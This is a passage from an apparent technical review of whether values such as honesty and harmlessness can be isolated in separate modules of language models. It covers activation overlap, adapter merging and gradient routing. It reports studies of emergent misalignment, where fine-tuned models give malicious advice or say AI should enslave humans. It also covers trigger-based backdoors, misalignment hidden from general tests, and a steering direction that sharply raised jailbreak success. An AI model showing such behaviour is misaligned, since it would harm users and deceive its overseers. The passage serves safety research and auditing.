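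Cho and colleagues then reversed the component along the moral direction in Qwen2.5 7B while it rated prices. At the best layer, the correlation between its ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55. Grammar ratings also improved when they did this in the middle layers, and ratings of unrelated qualities, such as the size of animals, didn't change consistently. They call the intervention ablation, but they used reversal because setting the component to zero gave unreliable results. The improvement is harder to explain with reversal, because if the model simply added moral value to its estimate of the price, reversing the moral part should have distorted the estimate just as much in the other direction.

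The result supports both sides of the argument about modules. The moral direction was distinct enough for an intervention to change moral judgements and improve two other kinds of judgement, so keeping different kinds of value apart might prevent such errors. But the mixing was already present in base models, before any training in values. If a module assesses helpfulness from the activity of a trunk with this mixing, moral content could already have distorted the signal it receives, even if the module itself is flawless.

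Large closed models didn't show the effect in their ratings, and its strength was almost unrelated to size among the models tested, so entanglement is not inevitable. The experiments tested how models judge sentences, so they don't establish that a model's honesty interferes with its helpfulness.

### Attention heads that serve several values

In *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads linked to harmlessness, honesty, helpfulness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each value, they trained a probe on each head's activity at the end of a question and answer, then selected the 15% of heads whose probes were most accurate.

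For the first three values, they counted the heads that appeared on two lists. The percentages below divide those counts by the length of each list:

| Model | Heads per value | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Harmlessness and honesty | Helpfulness and honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 154 | 86 (56%) | 95 (62%) | 89 (58%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 101 | 50 (50%) | 60 (59%) | 53 (52%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 173 | 105 (61%) | 116 (67%) | 117 (68%) |
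| Qwen3-4B | 173 | 99 (57%) | 116 (67%) | 106 (61%) |

By chance, the lists of heads would share about 15%. In Llama-3.1-8B, at most 59 of the 154 honesty heads are not shared with either of the other two values. Ma and colleagues describe the overlap between the three values as substantial. But their proof that developers can adjust several values at once assumes that any two values share only a small fraction of their heads, so it doesn't apply to these three values as measured.

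A shared head can still represent different values in different directions. Within the shared heads, the average angle between the harmlessness and honesty directions was 87 to 94 degrees, depending on the model, which is nearly perpendicular. The harmlessness and helpfulness directions were closer, at 64 to 72 degrees. An auditor would therefore learn more from the directions inside heads than from a list of heads.

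Ma and colleagues tested whether the heads matter by masking them, which reduces their output to almost nothing. Masking the honesty heads of Llama-3.1-8B lowered its share of honest answers from 61% to 14%, while masking the same number of random heads lowered it to 40% on average. Masking a value's own heads did reliably more damage than random masking in all six models for honesty and helpfulness, and in four of them for harmlessness. Masking the heads for any one of these values also affected the other two.

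A model may simply need these heads to write a good answer of any kind. Ma and colleagues argue against this on the grounds that masking didn't affect the prediction of ordinary text. But their prediction scores are identical to two decimal places whether they masked no heads, value heads or random heads. Random masking cut Llama's honesty score by a third, so an error most likely kept the masking from taking effect in the prediction test.

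The lists also depend on how researchers label the training examples. When Ma and colleagues counted only responses with the lowest rating as negative examples, instead of those with the two lowest, the new ranking of helpfulness heads correlated with the old one at 0.81, but the coherence rankings correlated at only 0.24. Masking the original coherence heads lowered the coherence score from 0.79 to 0.22, while masking the new ones raised it to 0.85.

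### Values a model holds and values it is told to express

A single value may have more than one direction. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) found two directions for each of the ten values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which include benevolence, achievement, security and power. The intrinsic direction came from responses that a model gave without instructions, and the prompted direction came from responses to a system prompt that told it to prioritize the value.

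The two directions had a positive cosine in every layer, and Han and colleagues tested the shared and separate parts by adding them to the activity of Qwen2.5-7B. These are the average increases in the target value, over ten values and five languages:

| Direction added | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free-form answers (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Intrinsic, without the shared part | +0.47 | +0.48 |
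| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Prompted, without the shared part | +1.62 | +0.52 |

On the questionnaire, the prompted direction kept 73% of its effect after the shared part was removed, while the intrinsic direction kept 27%. In free-form answers, both kept about half. The shared part therefore matters for both directions, and the prompted direction also has something extra that helps most on questionnaires.

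Much of that extra part seems to be obedience. The difference between the prompted and intrinsic directions was similar for all ten values, with an average cosine similarity of 0.48. When Han and colleagues added the average difference to Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate of prompts that encourage harmful answers rose from 13.3% to 97.2% on one benchmark. An attack counted as successful if any of nine attempts worked.

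An auditor who finds an "honesty direction" by telling a model to be honest may therefore be partly measuring how well the model follows instructions. Separately trained modules could have the same problem. Kashyap and colleagues trained each of the model copies used in AlignX with a system prompt that stated its value, so each expert may have learned some general instruction-following as well as its assigned value.

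### The argument that some overlap is correct

Some of this overlap may be accurate rather than a defect, because human values are themselves correlated. In Schwartz's theory they form a circle, with similar values such as benevolence and universalism next to each other and opposing ones such as benevolence and achievement on opposite sides. A model that had learned human values accurately should reflect these relationships, and a design that forced every value to be independent would misrepresent them. A warning that two medicines are dangerous together is honest, helpful and harmless at once, so assigning it to one module would be arbitrary.

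There is some evidence that models learn such relationships. When Han and colleagues plotted the shared directions for the ten values in two dimensions, the arrangement resembled Schwartz's circle. The parts that differed between intrinsic and prompted expression showed no such pattern.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) distinguishes three ways a model's moral directions could be arranged: collapse, where they all merge into one; isolation, where they are perpendicular and unrelated; and integration, where they are distinct but related. In the small model OLMo-2 1B, the directions for six moral concerns, including care, fairness and loyalty, had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. This fits integration. The directions didn't fall into the two groups that moral psychology predicts,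 but the test can't rule those groups out, because with only six directions it could never have reached the usual threshold for significance.

In the same study, Reblitz-Richardson also found directions for dilemmas in which two moral concerns conflict, such as a nurse who breaks the rules to relieve a patient's pain. Most of each dilemma's direction was specific to the conflict and not accounted for by the directions for the two concerns. This is another reason to doubt that separate modules would be enough. Auditors often most want to understand conflicts between values, and inspecting each value separately could miss how the model represents those conflicts.

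However, values can be correlated without sharing parameters. Two separate modules can both make the warning about medicines more likely, for different reasons, just as two instruments can give correlated readings of height and weight.

Even if that argument is right, some overlaps may still be errors. Cho and colleagues could call the link between morality and grammar an error because people's ratings showed almost no such link. Auditors would need similar human ratings for honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, and none of these studies provides them.

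### When overlapping parts are still useful

An auditor can use parts that overlap, provided the overlap is known and stable. Suppose a model's activity contains an amount a of honesty and an amount b of harmlessness, along directions whose cosine is c. Measuring the activity along each direction gives two mixed readings:

r1 = a + cb and r2 = ca + b

An auditor who knows c can recover the amount of honesty:

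a = (r1 − c·r2) / (1 − c²)

With invented values of a = 2, b = 5 and c = 0.4, the readings are 4.0 and 5.8, and the formula correctly gives (4.0 − 2.32)/0.84 = 2. If an update raises the cosine to 0.6 but the auditor still uses 0.4, the readings become 5.0 and 6.2. The estimate is then (5.0 − 2.48)/0.84 = 3, so honesty appears to have risen by half although it hasn't changed.

The size of the overlap also matters, because the formula multiplies any error in r1 by 1/(1 − c²). That factor is 1.2 at a cosine of 0.4, but 6.5 at 0.92, the middle of the range that Mittal and colleagues first found. Moderate overlap is therefore easy to correct for, but when two directions are nearly identical, even small measurement errors become serious. Real models also have more than two values, and their effects may not add up as simply as the formula assumes.

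The evidence on stability is mixed. Reblitz-Richardson found similar geometry in models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and Han and colleagues' directions, extracted from English text, also worked in four other languages in Qwen2.5-7B. But Ponkshe and colleagues note that a direction that controls refusal in one version of a model may not survive further training. None of these studies retrained a model on one value and then measured whether that value's overlap with the others had changed. Until someone does, an auditor would have to measure the overlaps again after every update, so separate version histories would save less work than expected.

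## Side effects and interference in separately trained adapters

Values can overlap in the trunk an adapter is attached to, so training the adapter for one value can change others. An adapter that behaves well alone can also behave differently when other adapters are on. Researchers have studied both problems mostly with adapters for bad advice, coding and images. Their results show that these problems can occur in separately trained modules, but not how often they occur in modules for honesty or harmlessness.

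### Emergent misalignment

The best-known side effect is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow fault changes its behavior on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The model then gave malicious advice and wrote that AI should enslave humans.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. These rates depended heavily on the choice of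 questions, and GPT-4o's was only 6% on a set of 48 questions that the group had fixed in advance.

Models trained on secure code showed no similar change. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in the training examples had asked for it, for teaching, for instance. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the effect comes more from the intent the examples imply than from the code itself.

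Even a small adapter can cause emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it with a single rank-1 adapter in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. An auditor who tested an insecure-code adapter only on code would miss most of what the adapter does.

Value modules learn from good answers, so this exact failure is unlikely unless the data is faulty. But the effects of narrow training on good answers may spread too. OpenAI found that a little further fine-tuning, even on data unrelated to the original fault, could reverse the misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) traced an apparently instant reversal largely to differences in response length, although models still switched back and forth once the lengths matched. If good conduct spreads in the same way, an honesty module could make a model safer without making it evasive. This could explain why TrinityX's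 honesty module is unusually safe, if its scores are right.

### Why narrow training spreads

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) says the cause is still in dispute. One explanation is that a model represents different kinds of speaker, and training on bad examples makes it write as a malicious one. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) reports that training on bad advice strengthened features linked to misaligned characters and weakened features linked to a helpful assistant. Strengthening one of the helpful-assistant features reduced misalignment to below 1%.

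In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tested this explanation on Qwen2.5-14B. The model read identical text after two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Nadaf used the differences in the model's activity to find a set of "persona" directions. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. But removing the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the broader misalignment may have vanished only because the training no longer worked.

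Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization. They measured how far each test prompt was from the centre of the training data in the original model's activity. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The correlation would probably be weaker for single prompts, because they averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the best layer. They also found that, in an Olmo model, the misalignment directions from training on medical and financial advice were similar (a cosine of 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). This is hard to explain if both kinds of training bring out the same malicious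 character.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises another proposal, that training reaches a more stable solution and a lower loss when misbehaviour is general than when it is confined to one subject.

The disagreement affects which questions an auditor should ask. If training changes the model's whole character, almost any open-ended question might reveal it. If distance from the training data matters, the questions must resemble that data in both format and subject. There is good evidence that resemblance matters. When Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on number sequences with sinister associations, misalignment was strongest on questions structured like the training examples. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes a study in which later harmless training hid misalignment from general tests but left it intact on prompts that resembled the original training.

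An auditor also needs more than one measure of harm. Domingues and colleagues tracked eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, and found that models with similar overall misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed.

### Trained and untrained behaviour in one adapter

When developers combine adapters, intended effects and side effects can fade at different rates. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, studied four adapters that gave bad medical or financial advice and were also broadly misaligned. They mixed each with a partner adapter:

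ΔW = (1 − λ)ΔW1 + λΔW2

ΔW1 is the change that the misaligned adapter makes to a weight matrix, ΔW2 is the change that its partner makes, and λ is the partner's share. The table shows how much broad misalignment remained after mixing the medical adapter on Qwen2.5-14B with each partner. For the benign partner, the figures are percentages of the medical adapter's original rate. For the misaligned partner, they are percentages of the average of the two adapters' rates, weighted by their shares:

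| Partner | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another misaligned adapter | 89% | 91% | 83% | 96% | 95% |
| A benign adapter | 78% | 62% | 37% | 10% | 1% |

When the adapter trained to give misaligned medical answers was mixed with a benign partner at λ = 0.4, 37% of those answers remained, compared with only 10% of the broad misalignment, which it had not been trained to show. Across all four adapters, the trained behaviour lasted significantly better than the untrained behaviour in 22 of 28 comparisons, and the untrained behaviour never lasted significantly better. Someone who mixed a suspicious adapter with harmless ones and checked only its general behaviour might therefore miss the remaining bad medical answers.

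This may be another case of the distance effect. Zhou and Rodolà tested the medical adapters' trained behaviour with an existing set of questions that puts the same eight general questions in a medical setting. For example, a question about being bored becomes one about being bored in a hospital. The two sets differ mainly in how close they are to the training data.

The result also matters for routers, because the order was the same when Zhou and Rodolà reduced an adapter's strength without adding a partner. An audit at one strength therefore doesn't cover the others, since a module might show few side effects when a router gives it a weight of 0.6 and many more on questions where its weight rises to 0.9.

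Another of their experiments is more encouraging for separate training. They tested whether adapters that answer questions about another model's internal activity could uncover a secret word that the model had learned to conceal. Neither of two adapters, each trained on a different task, got more than 9.5% right, and no merge of the two exceeded 12.6%, but an adapter trained on both tasks together got 23.7%. In this case, testing the separate adapters gave a fair idea of what their merge could do, whereas joint training created an ability that neither adapter had.

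### The part of an adapter that is the same for every input

An adapter's contents may be simpler than its size suggests. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, divided the output of rank-8 adapters into two parts. Write z for the vector that enters a weight matrix and μ for the average of that vector over many inputs. The adapter's output is then

ABz = ABμ + AB(z − μ)

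The term ABμ is constant, and AB(z − μ) varies with the input. Suppose an adapter's outputs for three prompts are (4, 2), (4, −2) and (4, 0). The constant part is their average, (4, 0), and the varying parts are (0, 2), (0, −2) and (0, 0). The constant part has a squared length of 16, which is 86% of the outputs' average squared length of 18.67. In the real adapters, the share was about 89%.

Gröger and colleagues call ABμ the "shared component" because it is the same for every input to a given adapter. An honesty adapter and a harmlessness adapter would each have their own ABμ, and the two could point in completely different directions.

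They then switched off one part at a time in 18 models. The table shows how much of the adapter's improvement over the original model remained:

| Behaviour | Constant part only | Varying part only |
|---|---|---|
| Traits: answering in a given language, persona or format | 88% | 33% |
| Transformations, such as copying the input | 92% | 57% |
| Arbitrary rules, such as a letter cipher | 74% | 26% |

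The percentages in a row don't have to add up to 100, because later layers process the two parts together. For traits, a full-rank update kept 69% of its gain with the constant part alone and 26% without it, so low rank alone doesn't explain the pattern. The exact loss from removing the constant part is less certain. On a separate set of 17 knowledge and reasoning tasks, adapters kept 61%, 75% or 84% of their gain, depending on how Gröger and colleagues removed that part.

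For a trait adapter, an auditor could therefore start with one vector per matrix instead of a rule whose output varies with the input. Unlike the individual columns of A, this vector stays the same however the adapter is factored. The auditor could compare it with known directions for honesty or refusal, or add it to the trunk and see what changes.

Gröger and colleagues trained an even simpler design, the "shift adapter", which adds one fixed vector per layer. On the knowledge and reasoning tasks, shift adapters performed about as well as ordinary adapters (74.6% accuracy against 74.5%). In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a shift adapter has about 43,000 parameters, while a rank-8 adapter has 9.2 million.

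However, a simple description of the adapter does not describe the system's behaviour. The same push can affect two prompts differently because the trunk's later layers process it along with the rest of the prompt. This is why a constant vector can make a model copy whatever it reads. The trunk can already copy, and the vector switches that ability on. The same may be true of honesty, but none of the four traits involved honesty or any other moral value.

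The varying part could also hide the behaviour an auditor most needs to find. Betley and colleagues trained models that were misaligned only when a trigger, such as a specific word, appeared in the prompt. A rare trigger barely affects the average, so an auditor who read only the constant part would probably miss the misalignment.

Combining traits could be difficult even with such simple adapters. Gröger and colleagues rotated the shift vector for one trait towards the vector for another. The rotated vector kept 90% of its effect at 13 degrees and half at 26 degrees. If two vectors are perpendicular and equally long, adding the second to the first at 49% strength also produces a vector 26 degrees from the first. But rotation weakens the original push, while addition leaves it in place, so traits may combine better than these figures imply.

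### Cross terms when developers add the factors

Some interference comes from the method of merging. The exact sum of two adapters is A1B1 + A2B2. It is also possible to add the factors first and multiply afterwards, which gives

(A1 + A2)(B1 + B2) = A1B1 + A2B2 + A1B2 + A2B1

The last two terms are cross terms, which belong to neither adapter. In each adapter, B determines what it responds to and A determines what it does in response. Suppose an honesty adapter responds to uncertainty by hedging, and a harmlessness adapter responds to danger by refusing. A1B2 then makes the model hedge in response to danger, and A2B1 makes it refuse in response to uncertainty. With invented strengths of 1 for everything, the results are:

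| Question | Exact sum: hedging | Exact sum: refusal | Factors added: hedging | Factors added: refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain and harmless | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Certain and dangerous | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uncertain and dangerous | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

An auditor who had tested both adapters separately would not expect the system to refuse a harmless question just because the answer is uncertain. The cross terms also depend on details that have no effect when an adapter is used alone. Reversing the sign of every number in both A1 and B1 leaves A1B1 unchanged but reverses both cross terms, which changes refusal from 1 to −1 for the uncertain, harmless question. Two adapter files that behave identically on their own can therefore give different results when merged with the same second adapter.

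The number of cross terms grows from two with two adapters to six with three and twelve with four. Developers can avoid cross terms by placing A1 and A2 side by side and stacking B1 on top of B2. The product is then exactly A1B1 + A2B2, but the combined adapter has a higher rank.

### Keeping adapters orthogonal

Even an exact sum can cause interference if the adapters change the same directions. In *LoRI*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2025) fixed the factor that reads the input (B in the notation above) at random values and trained only the factor that writes the output. Random directions in a large model are nearly perpendicular, so the adapters are approximately orthogonal. The group trained adapters for language understanding, mathematics, code and safety on Llama-3-8B, then merged all four. The safety score is the share of harmful requests the model refused, and the code score is the share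 of programming problems it solved within ten attempts.

| Set-up | Safety | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapters, each alone | 91.6 | 50.8 | 64.4 |
| Ordinary adapters, exact sum | 84.4 | 22.3 | 57.8 |
| Ordinary adapters, factors added | 79.4 | 23.3 | 54.1 |
| LoRI adapters, each alone | 92.8 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| LoRI adapters, exact sum | 86.6 | 62.2 | 55.8 |
| LoRI adapters, factors added | 85.9 | 60.3 | 53.8 |

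LoRI protected coding ability very well. It also made the cross terms nearly harmless for safety: adding the factors instead of taking the exact sum lowered the safety score by 0.7 points, compared with 5.0 for ordinary adapters. But even with the exact sum, LoRI's safety score fell by 6.2 points, almost as much as the 7.2 points for ordinary adapters. Merging may also have reduced each adapter's strength, so interference may not account for the whole loss.

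Zhang, You and colleagues conclude that merging may not be enough when strong safety guarantees are required. They suggest training a safety adapter first and then training it further on each task. This preserved safety better than merging did, but it leaves no separate safety module for an auditor to inspect or switch off.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, tested whether strict orthogonality would do more. They trained image-generation adapters for 30 concepts and merged them in pairs. They used a random mask to let at most one of the two adapters contribute to each position in an adapted layer's output, which made the contributions exactly orthogonal. As a control, they used independent masks that dropped as many values but allowed overlap.

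Orthogonality made almost no difference to how well the images represented both concepts. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is identical, images from the two masking methods scored 0.93. Five participants compared images from the two methods and preferred the orthogonal version in 52.7% of cases. They preferred a plain sum to the orthogonal version in 81.3% of cases, probably because masking lowered image quality.

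Adapters with perpendicular outputs can still interact in the next layer of the network. Suppose one adapter outputs (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), and a neuron in the next layer adds the two coordinates, subtracts 1.5 and sets negative results to zero. Either adapter alone leaves the neuron at zero, but together they bring it to 0.5. Two value modules could therefore cause a behaviour together that neither causes alone, even if developers carefully keep their updates separate.

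### Suppressed behaviour that returns

Some modules work by suppressing a behavior the trunk already has, so weakening them can bring it back. Zou (2026), in *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces*, trained one adapter for Qwen3-14B on medical text and another to follow instructions, then merged them with weights that summed to one. As the medical adapter's weight rose and the instruction adapter's fell, the model increasingly wrote out its reasoning, even though the prompt forbade this and the instruction adapter had suppressed it.

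Zou attributes this to a conflict between the adapters in the last 6–10 layers, but the evidence for that is weak. The headline result is that reasoning appeared 3 to 15 times as often as with the instruction adapter alone. But this figure comes from giving the medical adapter a weight of 1 and the instruction adapter a weight of 0, so it doesn't measure a mixture. The detailed results for eight model families also come from models without adapters. Zou notes that the medical training data may have contained written-out reasoning.

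The simplest explanation is that the instruction adapter had less weight, so it suppressed less. That would still matter for value modules. A harmlessness module might be suppressing a harmful tendency in the trunk. If the weights have to sum to one, giving more weight to a helpfulness module could bring that tendency back, even if the helpfulness module itself has no flaws.

### What inspecting each module alone leaves open

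An auditor who inspects each module alone learns how the trunk behaves with that module at the strengths tested. Zhou and Rodolà conclude that such an audit describes a merged system only if the other components share the behaviour in question. Value modules rarely share it, because developers train them separately so that they will do different things.

A fault found in a single module is worth reporting even if the merged system passes every test, because a later change in weights could bring it out again. A clean result for a single module is less informative. The auditor can at least rule out cross terms by comparing the exact sum of the adapters with the weights the company uses. The remaining checks have to be run on the complete system, over the range of weights its router can assign, with both general questions and questions close to each module's training data.

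Some systems choose which adapters to combine for each input, so auditors have no fixed combination to test. Lee, Das and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA on the Go*, describe one that selects 20 adapters from a pool of 260. In one version, adapters with larger outputs get more weight, so an adapter that produces large outputs on every prompt could gain influence even where it isn't relevant. An auditor of such a system has to examine the selection rule as closely as the adapters, and repeat the work when developers add an adapter to the pool.

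## Training methods that force a function into one module

Training adapters separately controls which examples each adapter learns from, but not what the trunk has already learned or what else an adapter learns from those examples. Since 2024, several groups have tried a more direct method, choosing which parameters each training example may change. These experiments provide the strongest evidence that a function can stay in one removable part of a network. Most of them isolate a subject, such as virology or Spanish, but one from October 2026 isolates a disposition in a language model.

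### How gradient routing works

A network learns from an example in two passes. In the forward pass, it makes a prediction. In the backward pass, the training program calculates the gradient, which shows how changing each parameter would change the error, and then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, alters only the backward pass. It multiplies parts of the gradient by a mask, usually of zeros and ones, so that an example can change some parameters and not others.

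To isolate knowledge of virology, for instance, developers would take four steps:

1. They label the virology examples in the training data, which can be whole documents or single words.
2. They reserve some neurons as the virology module and set the mask to zero everywhere else for the labelled examples.
3. They train the network on all the data, with the module active in the forward pass.
4. They delete the module.

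Suppose one parameter outside the module is 2.00 and one inside it is 1.00, and an example would normally lower them by 0.04 and 0.03. An unlabelled example changes them to 1.96 and 0.97. A labelled virology example leaves the outside parameter at 2.00 and lowers only the inside one, to 0.97, so whatever the network learns from that example has to go into the module.

Cloud and colleagues tested gradient routing on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned trees, forests or woodland. They wanted a small language model that was bad at forest stories and good at all others. When they had labelled every forest story, the most robust method was data filtering, which trains a model without those stories. When some forest stories had no label, gradient routing removed more of the ability than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount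 of text they routed.

Masks alone don't guarantee a clean split. In the handwritten-digit autoencoder, Cloud and colleagues routed the digits 0–4 to one half of the network's internal code and 5–9 to the other half. As intended, a new decoder that received only the second half reconstructed 5–9 with an error of 0.08 and 0–4 with an error of 0.32. But this required a penalty on large values in the code. Without the penalty, the error was 0.32 for both groups. With a penalty and no routing, an autoencoder trained only on 5–9 achieved most of the same separation, with errors of 0.11 on 5–9 and 0.27 on 0–4. Developers who train value adapters separately could easily add such a penalty, although a result on digits is little evidence of whether it would help.

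### Absorption

Developers could leave out any virology examples they can label, so the case for routing depends on how it handles the examples they fail to label. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to one position in a language model's internal activity. Related words they had not routed, such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", became associated with the same position.

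They call this effect absorption and explain it as follows. The labelled examples build useful features in the module. The module is also active when the network reads unlabelled text on the same subject, so those features help to predict that text. This lowers the error, which leaves a weaker training signal for the rest of the network to learn the same features.

The explanation requires the module to be active while the model trains on unlabelled examples. DEMix, an older design, gives each subject its own expert and runs only one expert per layer on a given text. An unlabelled forest story therefore goes to the general expert, which has to learn about forests by itself. In the story experiment, whenever labels were missing, deleting DEMix's forest expert made the model better at forest stories. Value adapters trained one at a time have the same weakness. The honesty adapter is absent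 while the helpfulness adapter is learning, so it can't absorb the parts of the helpfulness data that concern honesty.

### Measuring how much gets out

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking. It treats training text in three ways:

| Training text | Module in the forward pass | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
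| Labelled as the target subject | On | Only the module |
| Labelled as something else | Off | Everything except the module |
| Unlabelled | On | All |

The method in the second row trains the network to work without the module, so deleting the module does less damage. The main experiment trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, with the aim of removing Spanish. The module consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each layer.

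To measure leakage, Shilov and colleagues first trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish. This gave them a curve that converts an error on Spanish text into an amount of Spanish training. They then left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, or 144 million tokens, and trained a model with masking. After they removed the module, the model did as well on Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 Spanish tokens:

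leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 = 0.0067

On this scale, filtering always has a leakage of 1, because a filtered model learns from every Spanish token that the filter misses. In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled.

Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. However, the larger models had more training text, so the share that leaked could fall even if the amount didn't. Spanish is also an easy case because it has many words that English lacks, whereas honest answers and helpful ones use the same vocabulary.

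Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption directly by comparing how large an update unlabelled text produced in each set of parameters, relative to the size of those parameters. Spanish text produced much larger updates in the module than in the rest of the network. But Spanish and English text produced updates of similar size in the rest of the network, which is hard to reconcile with such low leakage. The researchers suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

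A second experiment used a realistic source of missing labels. A 254-million-parameter model was trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the target. Articles on medicine and chemistry also contain biology, but their labels don't show it. For comparison, a weak filter removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and the earth and environment. The masked model had less knowledge of biology than either filtered model, but kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered model. Masking also slowed training by the equivalent of losing about 5% of the training compute.

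The masked model needed 350 steps of further training on biology to match an unfiltered model, as did the model trained with the strict filter. With a conventional method that removes knowledge after training, it took only 50 steps. This matters for the removal test because a function that returns quickly was probably still in the network.

### GRAM and the compute ratio

Roland and colleagues extended gradient routing to several removable modules in one model. Their method, GRAM, was published in July 2026 and stands for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. It adds small blocks beside the ordinary feed-forward block in every layer, and the output of the layer is

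h_out = m1E1(h_in) + m2E2(h_in) + … + mNEN(h_in)

E1 is the large core block, and its switch m1 is always 1. The other blocks are the modules, and whoever runs the model sets each of their switches to 0 or 1 by hand. GRAM has no learned router, so an auditor has one fewer component to investigate than in TrinityX or H3Fusion.

The scores in these experiments are compute ratios. A compute ratio is the share of an ordinary model's training that would be enough to reach the same prediction error, or loss. Roland and colleagues fit a curve to the ordinary model's loss after s training steps:

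L(s) = A(s + s0)^(−α)

The ratio is the step at which the curve reaches the other model's loss, divided by the step at which it reaches the ordinary model's final loss. If s0 is zero, this simplifies to (ordinary model's loss / other model's loss)^(1/α). Suppose the ordinary model ends with a loss of 2.0 on virology and a model without the virology module has a loss of 2.5. If α is 0.5, the ratio is 0.8² = 0.64. If α is 0.1, which means the loss falls much more slowly, the ratio is 0.8¹⁰ = 0.11. The same gap in loss can therefore be equivalent to losing about a third of the training or nearly 90% of it. A ratio above 1 means the model does better than the ordinary one.

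Three settings control the training:

- Auxiliary spread is the probability that a module's data also updates the core. Raising it from 0 to 1 increased the score on retained topics from 0.88 to 1.04, but the score on removed topics also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89.
- Core robustness is the probability that a random module is on while the model reads general text. At 0, the model scored 0.98 on general text with all modules off, but 0.87 with one on. At 1, the core came to depend on the modules and scored only 0.79 without them. Middle values gave about 0.93 either way.
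- The auxiliary factor sets how often training draws on each module's data.

The first experiment used a 26-million-parameter model and children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters, had their own modules. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with several alternatives. The last column shows the score on removed topics after a little retraining on them.

| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
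|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters on a filtered trunk | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

One GRAM model behaved almost exactly like five models each trained on different stories. DEMix did badly at everything because it has no shared core, so each expert had to learn basic English from its own share of the data.

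With the topic removed, the model still scores 0.77, about the same as a model that never read a story about aliens, because predicting such a story mostly takes ordinary storytelling. Similarly, if the trunk learned from mostly truthful text, a system could remain fairly honest without its honesty module, even if developers had isolated that module well.

The next experiment used an 800-million-parameter model and more realistic material. The modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, each of which made up 0.25% of the training data. GRAM again matched filtering, as did separately trained adapters. In a smaller test, Roland and colleagues built GRAM's modules as adapters and found little difference, so the training method mattered more than the module's structure.

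The adapters' success may not carry over to ordinary value modules, because Roland and colleagues attached them to a trunk that had never been trained on the subject in question. Value adapters normally sit on a trunk that has already been trained on large amounts of honest and dishonest text, so switching one off removes much less.

### Missing labels, combined modules and larger models

GRAM was better than filtering or adapters at removing subjects when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data for a 400-million-parameter model. Filtering and adapters had to treat the unlabelled half as general text, while GRAM processed it with every module on and let it update the whole model. On the removed subjects, the model scored 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with either alternative, where lower is better. GRAM's general performance was slightly lower,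 at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

They attribute the advantage to absorption, but they haven't tested that explanation directly. GRAM also worked well in this experiment only with much smaller modules. The result is still relevant to values, because no developer could label every training passage that teaches a model something about honesty.

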